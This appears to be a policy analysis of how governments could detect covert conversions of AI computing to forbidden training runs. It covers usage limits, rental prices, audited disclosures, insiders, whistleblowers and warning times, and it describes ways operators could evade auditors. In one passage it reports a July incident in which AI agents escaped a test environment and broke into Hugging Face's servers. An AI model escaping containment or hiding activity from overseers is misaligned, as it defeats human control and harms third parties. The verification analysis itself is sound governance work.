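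Dean and Larsen's two hypothetical breakdowns of an AI company's computing, before and after a slowdown, give example figures for this. Their company rents out nothing, so *L* is zero. The last column applies the second breakdown to a company with a million H100-equivalents, about as many as Meta's frontier lab was using at the end of 2025, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

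| Use | Before a slowdown | After a slowdown | H100-equivalents after, in a fleet of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers (*S*) | 19% | 51% | 510,000 |
| Customer answers later used for training (*S*) | 2% | 1% | 10,000 |
| Programs that check for misuse (*S*) | 4% | 11% | 110,000 |
| Research that makes models more capable (*R*) | 64% | 19% | 190,000 |
| Other research (*R*) | 4% | 11% | 110,000 |
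| Idle (*I*) | 7% | 7% | 70,000 |

Beam's pretraining used about 14,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the 70,000 idle in this example, and its reinforcement learning used about 24,000, a third. The company could run the two stages one after the other without taking chips from customers or researchers. Dean and Larsen count spares, broken machines and newly installed racks as idle, so some of the 70,000 would not be ready to work, but a run of Beam's size needs only a minority of them.

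A bolder operator could take half of its research chips and half of the idle chips, keeping the other idle chips as spares. That comes to 185,000 H100-equivalents, about 13 times what Beam's pretraining used. If the network could connect that many chips and they worked as efficiently as Beam's did, they would perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 22 days, some 40 times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Customers would notice no change, but researchers would notice that their jobs had stopped.

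Growth makes a diversion even easier to hide. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, adding an average of about 3,700 a day. At that pace, four days' worth of new chips would be enough for Beam's pretraining. Because customers would never have had those chips, the only sign would be that their service improved slightly less than it might have.

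An operator might still prefer to take chips from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers, and asks whether chips for safety work should come from capability research or from customers. Taking them from capability research delays the most advanced models. Gan finds that the company does better to take them from customers if finishing those models would improve customer services by more than a certain threshold. A covert run has a different purpose, but some of the reasoning still applies. If the permitted experiments help to build the forbidden model, an operator in a hurry would be reluctant to stop them.

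Smaller operators have less choice. To free 14,000 H100-equivalents, a cloud firm with 20,000, no research of its own and 7% of its chips idle would have to take 12,600 from its customers, about two-thirds of what they rent. Many firms are broadly like this. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers together probably use under half of the world's AI computing. According to *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a paper by the investor Activant Capital, inference takes about two-thirds of all AI computing, up from a third in 2023. IFP's observation that the leading developers use most of their computing for new models is compatible with this, because so much of the world's capacity belongs to others.

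Governments could also limit how much computing large companies can convert without taking it from customers. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project (which also published Dean and Larsen's proposal), includes one such option, a temporary pause during which companies would have to spend all their computing on inference, with a minimum share for outside customers. *R* would then be zero, so a large conversion would have to take capacity from customers. Some chips would always be idle, though, and in the example they would be enough for five runs the size of Beam's pretraining.

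### What AI customers would notice

If a company diverted serving capacity to a covert training run, customers could see tighter usage limits, slower answers or fewer models to choose from. Usage limits are the easiest of these to track, because companies announce them and any subscriber can test them by using the service until they reach the limit.

Announced changes to usage limits can be hard to interpret. On 29 August 2026, Anthropic said that it would permanently raise the weekly limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, by 25% from 14 September. It added in the same thread that this was a 17% reduction "compared to today". Both statements were correct, as paddo (2026) shows in *The Raise That Is a Cut*, a programmer's blog post. If the old standard limit was 100, a temporary boost had raised it to 150 since 13 May, and the new permanent limit was 125. Saini (2026), in *Anthropic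 raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, reported the change as an increase, while the software developer Reece (2026) read the announcement several times and decided that it was "actually bad news".

An observer would face the same choice of baseline. The boost had lasted nearly four months and Anthropic had changed its end date several times, so many customers had come to see 150 as normal. Measured from 150, the company had just cut each customer's allowance by a sixth. In the worked example, a run the size of Beam's pretraining would need less than 3% of the chips that serve customers. An openly announced and apparently commercial change was therefore about six times larger, in proportion, than the cut that would free enough chips for a covert run.

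A limit also applies to each customer, whereas the identity concerns the total. If the number of customers doubles and each one's allowance falls by a sixth, the company may need many more serving chips than before. Something like this was happening in 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in a single quarter. An observer can't convert a change in limits into a number of chips without knowing how many people use the service and how heavily, which companies rarely publish.

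Response speed is easier to measure often. Anyone with an account can send the same test prompt every few minutes and record how long the first word takes to arrive and how fast the rest follows. When there are too few chips, requests queue and responses slow down, or the service returns errors. Rising demand can cause the same problems. The commentator Ojha, in *The Compute Crunch*, put Anthropic's service at about 99% availability during the shortage of spring 2026. That is roughly seven hours of downtime a month, compared with about four minutes at the usual internet standard of 99.99%. Ojha attributes the problem to demand. OpenAI's traffic from developers rose from about 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute in around five months, and a customer who uses AI agents (programs that work through a task in many steps) can need 10 to 100 times as much computing as one who only chats.

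A company can also free chips by withdrawing a model, since each model it offers needs its own machines to hold the weights. Developers can check the list of available models every day. Companies routinely retire old models when they release better ones, so a withdrawal would be stronger evidence of a covert run if no replacement appeared and the model's former users found the company's other models slower too.

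An operator could avoid most of these signs by using fewer chips to serve customers at the usual speed. It could send easy questions to a smaller model, or improve its software so that each chip answers more requests. Some customers would notice a drop in quality, but users often suspect companies of weakening their models, so an outsider would find it hard to tell a real drop from a rumour.

### What people who rent chips would notice

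Customers who rent chips from a cloud firm know exactly how many they have, and would know at once if the firm cancelled a reservation or refused to renew one. But these contracts are private and rarely come up for renewal. SemiAnalysis describes a market in which most chips are rented on contracts of at least six months, and AI developers prefer four or five years. A single long contract often covers 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 chips. Beam's pretraining used 6,144 GB300s, roughly an eighth to a quarter of one such contract.

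A developer that rents chips could convert them to a covert run itself without changing the cloud firm's rental figures. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the hardware they use and rent it mainly from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If OpenAI moved research chips it rents from Microsoft or another owner to a forbidden run, *L* would stay the same in the owner's accounts, and the owner would have to rely on its meters and network records to notice.

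Outsiders can monitor short-term rental more easily, since a researcher can request chips every hour and record which providers have none. SemiAnalysis points out that providers of on-demand chips usually change their prices only when their machines are nearly all idle or all in use. Posted prices therefore stay flat for long periods and then jump. The share of machines in use changes much sooner, and SemiAnalysis calls it the best frequent indicator of demand.

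SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month and publishes a contract price for one-year H100 rentals, which it considers the part of the market most sensitive to shortages. The firm also arranges rentals itself, so it can check the survey against real transactions, but it also has some stake in how people see the market.

The survey found that the rental price per chip rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, by which time on-demand chips of every type had sold out. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Prices for newer chips rose faster. The investor Tunguz reported that an index of B200 rental prices rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later.

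Commercial causes can explain all of this without a covert run. SemiAnalysis attributes it mainly to demand for AI agents, generated images and video, and open models. More expensive memory chips also raised server prices, which led some cloud firms to delay or abandon new clusters. Tunguz found that jumps in the B200 price coincided with releases of major models. AI developers were also renewing contracts on their older H100 clusters instead of letting the chips return to the market. Outsiders would see much the same thing if the developers were keeping the chips for a forbidden run.

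A shortage this severe also makes the indicators less useful. Once every provider has sold out, the share of machines in use can't rise, and the withdrawal of another 14,000 chips would barely register. Observers would learn more when chips were easy to find, because a provider suddenly running out would call for an explanation.

| Sign | How an outsider can measure it | How often | Who can do it | Common innocent cause |
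|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter usage limits | Company announcements; a paid account used until it stops | Daily | Any subscriber | More customers; a promotion ends |
| Slower answers, more errors | Timed test prompts; status pages | Every few minutes | Any customer | Surges in demand; faults |
| Withdrawn models | Lists of available models | Daily | Any developer | A newer model replaces the old one |
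| Reservations cancelled or not renewed | Reports from customers and brokers | When a contract ends, often after years | The customer, market analysts | Another customer pays more |
| Scarce on-demand chips | Repeated requests; share of listed machines in use | Hourly | Anyone with an account | General shortage |
| Higher rental prices | Surveys of contracts; short-term price indices | Monthly for contracts, more often for short-term rentals | Market analysts and their readers | Model releases; dearer components; mining |

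### A shortage with a known cause

A cryptocurrency boom in the spring of 2026 shows what happens when a new user takes over a large share of the rental market for computing capacity. Pearl is a blockchain that rewards people, called miners, for multiplying large tables of numbers. Its promoters said this work would be useful to AI. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, June 2026) found that the most popular mining program appeared to multiply random numbers and contained no sign of AI software.

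Miners nonetheless needed AI-capable chips, and Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported that they mostly rented them from cloud services such as Vast.ai. Pearl began operating in about March. On Vast.ai, the share of RTX 3090s (older gaming cards popular with small research groups) in use rose gradually from 57% to 77%. A free mining program came out on 15 May, and within days more than 95% were in use. The price of an RTX 3090 had been about 15 cents an hour for six months. Across the cheaper cards, prices rose by an average of 38%, and the share in use rose from 57% to 94%.

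Basu then estimated how much of the increase was due to mining. Rents for data-centre chips such as the H100, which few miners used, rose by about 15% over the same period. Basu attributed this rise to general demand for AI and the remaining 23 percentage points to Pearl. The method assumes that without mining, rents for both kinds of chip would have risen by the same percentage, which six months of stable prices support but don't prove. The measurements are also rough, as Basu gives a rise of 31% for the RTX 3090 in one place and 90% in another.

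Comparing operators would also help find conversions. If one operator's customers suddenly had fewer chips while similar firms' customers did not, general demand would probably not be the cause. The cause might be a conversion, but it might also be something else specific to that firm, such as a fire or a large new contract.

Pearl was easy to identify because it operated in public. Mining groups publish the number and speed of the machines that work for them, and the blockchain records the payments. Basu estimated from these figures that the network used the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090s and drew 112 megawatts. An operator hiding a training run would publish nothing comparable. Observers could investigate shortages that no known cause explained, but in early 2026 a shortage would have had several good explanations.

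Basu's figures also give a rough idea of how much a covert run would raise prices. Miners took about 37% of the cheap machines on Vast.ai and prices rose by 38%, or around 1% for each 1% of supply taken. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents were 10% to 15% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, which puts the total at 12 to 17 million. Withdrawing 14,000 would remove about 0.1% of that capacity and, if the same ratio held, raise rents by about 0.1%. By comparison, SemiAnalysis saw rents rise by 15% to 20% within a month.

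The true effect on prices could be larger, because most of the world's chips are not for rent and prices presumably climb more steeply when there is no spare capacity. Vast.ai had only about 2,000 of the cheaper machines, so some 740 were enough to move its prices. If a covert operator drew on a market that small, observers might well see prices jump. But an operator who wanted thousands of fast, well-connected chips would have little reason to go there.

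### When a government takes the capacity

A price index might show nothing unusual even if a conversion caused a shortage of cloud capacity. Posted on-demand prices often stay flat for months, and a government that ordered a conversion could also order or pay cloud firms not to raise their prices.

Customers would still face the shortage as refusals and waiting lists, so observers would have to record what people can actually get. SemiAnalysis has heard of customers who divide up their clusters and sublet the parts. If subletters charged far more than the official price, that would be evidence that the official price no longer reflected what customers would pay. Customers who could not get chips at home might also turn to foreign providers, as Moonshot AI reportedly did in Thailand, though for an unrelated reason.

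A government could hide some of the withdrawal by rationing domestic customers, who may not dare to complain, while protecting foreign customers, who can complain freely. It could also give a public reason, such as an emergency or a military need. Foreign observers would then know that capacity had been withdrawn, which is more than they could learn from most outside signs, but they would have to rely on the government's account of how it was being used unless an agreement gave them the right to check.

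### Publishing how the chips are used

Customers see at most two of the four terms in the identity. Dean and Larsen propose regular disclosures that would cover all four. Along with its breakdown, a company would publish its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 of its non-capability research projects, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that large developers must publish under California's SB 53, then move them to a channel with real legal liability, such as companies' financial reports.

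The random sample could catch a crude attempt to disguise a training run. If the company in the worked example recorded a run of 14,000 H100-equivalents as safety work, the run would make up about 13% of the other research, and there would be about a 98% chance that at least one of 30 samples came from it. The company would then have to invent a description that could survive an auditor's questions. Splitting the run into many small projects would not change that chance, and the company would have to invent more descriptions.

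A forbidden run would be easier to hide within the research that the agreement permits. The published breakdown gives the share of chips used to make models more capable but doesn't list individual jobs, so replacing permitted experiments with a forbidden run would not change any published percentage. An auditor could find the run only in the underlying records, which would link each research job to its code and data. The auditor would also be unable to read some customer requests, because some customers pay for a service that keeps no copy of their conversations. For those requests, the auditor would see the account and the number of tokens but no text.

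Dean and Larsen write that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies under pressure would have strong reasons to cheat. The 6% error is their own estimate for a system that no company has yet operated, and it assumes additional auditing.

Dean and Larsen worry most about two loopholes. A company could use computing that is not in its accounts, or it could record capability research as something else. Neither requires an outright lie. Staff with a target to meet tend to interpret the rules so that they can meet it, so Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company is doing neither. They also acknowledge that executives might deceive the auditor, or that a group inside the company might deceive the executives.

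Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, writes that an auditor has to check both that the computing it can see follows the claimed breakdown and that the company has no other computing. Lifland's example of the second problem is a company that uses another company's public model to do its AI research. Its own records would show few chips at work, and the other company's records would show an ordinary customer.

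Outside estimates are too imprecise to show how much computing capacity a company has. Epoch AI's range for Anthropic at the end of 2025 runs from 842,000 to 1.72 million H100-equivalents, a gap more than 60 times what Beam's pretraining used. An auditor would need contracts, invoices and a count of the chips. Those would be hard to obtain if the government were behind the conversion, and legal liability would help little, since a government is unlikely to prosecute a company for a false statement the government had requested.

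Customers could still provide a check that doesn't depend on the company's records. If a company reported that the share of its chips serving customers had risen from 19% to 51%, customers should see looser usage limits and faster responses, unless demand had grown just as fast. If the limits tightened, the auditor could ask for user and token figures showing that demand had grown enough to explain it, and compare those figures with the company's revenue.

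## Staff movements, secrecy and insiders

An operator can falsify the records an auditor reads, but someone has to make the false entries, and other people have to run the hidden job. Outsiders may notice changes in what these people do, and any of them could reveal the run. The chance of exposure depends on how many people the run needs.

### How many people would know

The credits in published reports are the best public evidence of team size. Baker and colleagues counted the names that three developers listed:

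| Model | "Core" contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

Each developer decides who counts as a contributor, so the figures are hard to compare. OpenAI's figures leave out Microsoft, which designed and managed the infrastructure for GPT-4's training. All three lists include people a covert run would not need, such as those who prepare a model for release, so the 28 people credited with training K2-Horizon are closer to the minimum. A conversion would probably involve a few dozen to a few hundred people.

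Covert use of a known data centre would involve fewer people than building and running a secret one. Baker and colleagues list who would know about each kind of violation. For a secret site, the list includes builders, security guards, finance staff, and the suppliers of chips and power. For covert use of a known site, it includes the researchers and engineers, the officials who gave the order, the cluster's managers, anyone whose job is to deceive the monitoring equipment, and people working on a permitted job that the operator has altered to hide the forbidden one. The last group might notice that something about their own work no longer made sense.

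The three models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, and AI has since taken over a growing share of the work. How small a team could now be is unclear, even to people with unusual access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already judged a staff survey that Anthropic relied on to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and partly because such questions are hard to answer accurately.

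Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has built a model of the speed-up from AI, although some of his colleagues disagree with it. A reader commented that if coding takes half of researchers' time and nothing can replace the other half, even instant coding could only double their output. By that reasoning, the work of 28 people would still need 14. AI that also designed the experiments and repaired failed runs could cut that number much further.

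Baker and colleagues expect that some people would remain even then, including leaders and the staff who maintain the data centre. They also suggest training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with a violation and to report it. An operator could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and could report it. Scher and Thiergart think a few years of research could probably make current systems refuse to break an international agreement, but that this may be extremely difficult with much more capable ones.

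### What outsiders can see

An observer can also use published credits to decide whom to watch. The core lists for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini contain about a thousand names, and fewer people if some changed jobs and appear twice. An intelligence agency could follow that many people, but doing so would be intrusive, and an operator could use people who are not on any list.

Outsiders usually hear about internal reassignments only when they involve prominent people. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an article from the newsletter Obsolete, describes a former senior employee's alarm at OpenAI's reassignment of Aleksander Mądry from a safety role. Few journalists would ask why an engineer who repairs failed training jobs had changed teams.

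A researcher's relocation might show up in the town listed on their professional profile. Engineers can operate a cluster from almost anywhere, so if a group of them moved to the same place, their employer might be trying to isolate them. One deleted profile means little, but if a dozen members of one team deleted theirs in the same week, an observer with saved copies would have a real lead. Many people let their profiles go out of date, however, so an operator would attract less attention by leaving them alone, and unchanged profiles offer little reassurance.

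Governments don't publish who holds a security clearance, but job advertisements often state that a post requires one. AI companies that do defence work advertise such posts anyway, so these advertisements are weak evidence of a covert run. Limits on staff travel would be visible mainly at conferences, where organisers publish the names of speakers. The three largest machine-learning conferences each meet once a year, and a run like Beam's, which took about seven weeks, could fit between two of them.

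Hiring could be the most useful of these signs, because under pacing of the kind IFP describes, staff would be leaving training research. A company that began recalling training specialists it had reassigned, or a cloud firm that began recruiting them without ever having trained a model, would be going against that trend. Job advertisements and recruiters would reveal some of these moves, but a company with an approved run could give that as its reason.

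### The silence of the physics journals

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, made the best-known inference of secret research from a lack of publications. In 1940, he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, and the American journal *Physical Review* had published the result. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no responses, and the Americans who had been writing about nuclear fission had stopped publishing on it.

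Flyorov concluded that the United States had made the subject secret because it was working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. American physicists had in fact agreed in 1940 to hold back their papers on fission. Stalin approved a small programme later in 1942, partly because of Flyorov's letter and partly because Soviet agents in Britain had been reporting on bomb research there since 1941.

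Flyorov's inference worked because physicists had published around a hundred papers on fission within about a year of its discovery, and no ordinary cause would make all the leading Americans lose interest at once. He also knew the field well enough to know who should have replied to him. He noticed the silence more than a year after it began, but the Americans needed another three years to build a bomb, so the news came early enough to be useful.

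An observer of AI companies would have none of these advantages. The companies already publish little about how they train their best models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to share publicly. Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote Baker and colleagues' study, said he left OpenAI partly because of limits on what he could publish. Researchers also change employers often, so someone who disappears from one company's papers may have joined another.

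Companies that obeyed a training cap would also publish less, because they would have no large new runs to describe. If governments adopted MIRI's proposed ban on research into better training methods as well, compliance would end papers on that subject too.

A silence also takes time to become noticeable. Suppose a team normally publishes *m* papers in a given period, at random moments. The chance that it publishes none is

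e<sup>−*m*</sup>

A team that averages 12 papers a year has about a one in 160,000 chance of publishing none in a given year. Over the seven weeks of a run like Beam's, it would publish 1.6 papers on average, and the chance of publishing none is about 20%. Papers also appear months after the work they describe, so the team's earlier results could keep coming out until the run had finished.

If people who normally publish a lot stopped publishing, that would still be some evidence. If a state, such as the cloud firm's own government, staffed a conversion with researchers from universities or a national laboratory, specialists in large training runs could stop publishing at around the same time. An observer could then follow Flyorov's reasoning and ask what each of them was working on now, and the group would be small enough to check by other means.

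### Whistleblowers and interviews

What Baker and colleagues call personnel-based verification relies on the difficulty of keeping a secret in a large group. Its three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. If *n* people know about a run, and each has the same independent chance *q* of reporting it before it ends, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the same formula as for finding a falsified network record.

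| People who know | *q* = 0.1% | *q* = 1% | *q* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1% | 13% | 51% |
| 28 | 3% | 25% | 76% |
| 85 | 8% | 57% | 99% |
| 287 | 25% | 94% | more than 99.9% |

Nobody has measured *q*, the chance that any one person would report, for AI staff, so these values are only illustrations. They help explain why researchers disagree about whistleblower programmes and interviews, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be effective and Baker and colleagues call unclear in their effectiveness. With a few hundred people involved, even a small willingness to report is enough, but with 14 the programme depends almost entirely on who they are. An operator would choose people it trusted, so *q* would probably be lowest when the fewest people were involved.

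The agreement can try to raise *q*. Baker and colleagues start with how a whistleblower can make contact, because a state-backed operator could block or alter messages as well as punish the sender. Encryption doesn't help if the state has compromised the whistleblower's computer or there is a camera in the room. They propose that the operator regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectors secure. If everyone went and stayed for the same length of time, a visit would not identify anyone as a whistleblower.

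Operators might leave key people off the list or send impostors. Inspectors could check the list against publications and social media, and test whether visitors had the knowledge their jobs required. Visitors could also report the deception. Sending everyone would be impractical at a company the size of Amazon's cloud business, with about 100,000 employees, so the visits would have to focus on the people most likely to know about a covert run.

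An employee can help an auditor without knowing that a violation has taken place. Baker and colleagues suggest putting the operator's declarations on a computer in a supervised room, where employees can check the entries about their own work without the operator or the auditor seeing the screen. If chips had been converted to a covert training run, a cluster manager might see that 6,000 of them were declared as serving customers in a week when none were, and would only have to report the mismatch. This is probably the most useful thing an insider could do for an auditor, because it tests the records that Dean and Larsen's disclosures depend on.

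Rewards could help too. The US securities regulator awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, with each receiving 10% to 30% of the fines their information led to. Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that investigators could confirm independently, since money also encourages people to invent them. They suggest asylum for people who would be in danger at home.

Interviews can expose a violation even if nobody intends to reveal it, because a group that has agreed to lie may struggle to keep its story consistent. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but governments could abuse them, so Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them.

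### Assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies began letting outsiders work among their staff. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called employee-like access for such teams "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", in an essay quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team this access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results, but Anthropic can require some redactions.

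Gyges argues that METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to the company, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. The last point matters most for an agreement between states, because an assessor could warn of a conversion only until the operator removed it, although the removal would itself be a warning sign. Judging by METR's November assessment, a foreign government would receive a conclusion without most of the strongest evidence, from an American nonprofit whose staff have friends at the company.

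OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR and three AI research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, as assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of partners but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

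Under the terms of their access, these assessors could learn little about a covert run. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce will have access to a handful of models and selected tests. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would include a covertly trained model. Transluce can give its complete findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which might help if executives were deceiving the board, but not if the government had ordered the run.

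Apollo Research will see more of the training process. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment during training, testing and internal use. They can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. The company therefore learns who wants to talk, which is close to the opposite of the visits Baker and colleagues propose. NPR also quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. AI Frontiers' proposal would give inspectors access to such messages.

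OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. None of the four assessors is there to look for hidden training, so it would be unfair to judge them as treaty inspectors, but their arrangements give governments a first set of working terms to improve on. Apollo Research and Transluce both kept the right to describe publicly the limits on their work, and Transluce will list the requests that OpenAI refused. If a treaty inspector could report being refused access to one cluster's logs, the other side would know where to look next.

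### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 9 October the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers believe OpenAI put its corporate interests ahead of safety.

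Their accounts concern contact with outsiders. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of the company's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

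Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but it may make little difference to a potential whistleblower. An employee can lose their job for misjudging what counts as sensitive if the company is right, or for doing what the company asked if the researchers are right. Either way, colleagues have a reason to say less to outside evaluators, as the three said they feared. In an earlier letter, Senator Schatz's office asked OpenAI whether it followed the strict rules against retaliation that it imposed on its suppliers.

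The case also shows how quickly a dispute inside an American company can become public. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals, and the researchers published their letter and gave accounts under their names. That dispute was about contact with an evaluator, and a person who knew of a treaty violation would have more to report and more to lose. Baker and colleagues propose that the operator and the inspectors agree in advance, in writing, on what a whistleblower may disclose, so that an employee could describe a suspected violation but not carry away code or weights. Such a rule might have settled the dispute at OpenAI, or at least narrowed it.

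### Insiders under an authoritarian state

In an authoritarian state, many of these channels would be weaker. Journalists could not freely report a dismissal, and the state could watch employees closely and keep them from leaving the country. A reward or an offer of asylum would mean little to someone whose family cannot travel. Secrecy and travel limits would also be weaker warning signs to outside observers where they are already routine.

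Cooperative measures would matter more where a state can intimidate its staff. If an agreement required staff to visit the inspectors' building, the state could threaten them beforehand, but it would have to keep every visitor loyal on every visit. If it refused to send them, Baker and colleagues note that governments could treat the refusal to cooperate as presumed evidence of a violation, as they can under nuclear non-proliferation rules.

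A democracy can keep secrets too, particularly if its government orders the work and its staff consider it patriotic. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build an atomic bomb, hid its purpose from the public and from most of its workers. Soviet intelligence learned about it from scientists motivated by sympathy for the Soviet Union, so a better-designed rewards scheme would have been irrelevant. An American engineer who told China about a covert run today would risk prosecution for espionage, unless both the agreement and domestic law protected the disclosure.

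China would therefore find it easier than the United States to check an agreement between them through people. China could learn a good deal from American newspapers, while the United States would depend more on spies and intercepted messages. Baker and colleagues think that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on each of the two powers to watch the other. The International Atomic Energy Agency has likewise often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself. However, a national agency may not want to reveal its source, and other governments would then have to decide whether to accept an accusation without seeing the evidence.

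## How much warning the signs give

A forbidden training run continues while governments argue over whether to believe an accusation. Wasil and colleagues call a warning sign early if it arrives before the cheating state has gained any meaningful advantage. They note that a 1946 American report on controlling atomic energy discussed the same idea. Whether a sign of conversion is early in this sense depends mostly on how long the run lasts, which anyone can estimate.

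### How long a run takes

The length of a run is

run length = total operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

The last term accounts for the time chips spend in each step waiting for memory or for one another. Suppose an operator converts 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40% of that peak. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and a run of 10²⁷ takes about 290 days.

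For scale, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5. The 100,000 chips would be about 6% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its computing that year for research and training, so converting them would take about an eighth of that half.

The 40% of peak performance is the least certain number here. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100s. Meta counted interruptions over 54 days of training. If that was the whole run, the chips averaged about 50% of peak. If the run lasted longer, they averaged less. Beam's published figures imply about 13%, partly because models that use a small fraction of their weights for each token tend to need more traffic between chips. At 13%, the run of 10²⁶ operations would take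 three months instead of one.

Scher and colleagues err in the other direction, underestimating how long a run would take. They write that 16 H100s would need around a week to perform 10²² operations, which is right only if the chips run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, it would take 18 days, and 10,000 chips would cross the draft's main limit of 10²⁴ operations in nearly three days, not 28 hours. An inspectorate that planned around the shorter times would be on the safe side.

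### From run length to warning time

An observer may also notice something before the run starts, and needs time to be sure of it. Counting from the day the operator begins to prepare,

warning time = preparation + run length − delay before a sign appears − time to confirm it

If the result is negative, the operator has the model before the observer is sure that anyone is training one.

The table applies this to three hypothetical operators, two companies and a state. The early signs come from staff, customers and cabling, and the late ones from power and chip readings. The companies' preparation times follow the calendar Erben and colleagues gave for ordinary training runs. The state's preparation time, the delays and the confirmation times are guesses, because nobody has measured them for a conversion. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for 10²⁶ operations and the second for 10²⁷.

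| | Company that already trains models | Company that only serves them | State pooling several firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents converted | 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Preparation | 14 days | 90 days | 30 days |
| Run length | 29 / 290 days | 29 / 290 days | 10 / 96 days |
| Early signs | Engineers leave their usual projects; customers and cabling probably unaffected | Recruitment of training specialists; customers refused; new cable between racks | Specialists leave several employers; customers of several firms lose capacity; new links between sites |
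| Early signs appear | Day 7 | Day 30 | Day 10 |
| Warning from early signs, if confirming them takes 30 days | 6 / 267 days | 59 / 320 days | 0 / 86 days |
| Late signs | Power cycle; chip readings | Power cycle; chip readings; a new daily rhythm | Power cycle and chip readings at several sites |
| Late signs appear | Day 15 | Day 91 | Day 31 |
| Warning from late signs, if confirming them takes 7 days | 21 / 282 days | 21 / 282 days | 2 / 88 days |

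For the company that already trains models, the late signs give more warning than the early ones. An engineer's change of team has many innocent explanations, and ruling them out takes nearly all the time gained by noticing it early. Chip readings are available only once the run has begun, but an inspector can check them within days. Early signs help a lot with the shorter run only for the company that just serves models, because it has so much to do before the run can start.

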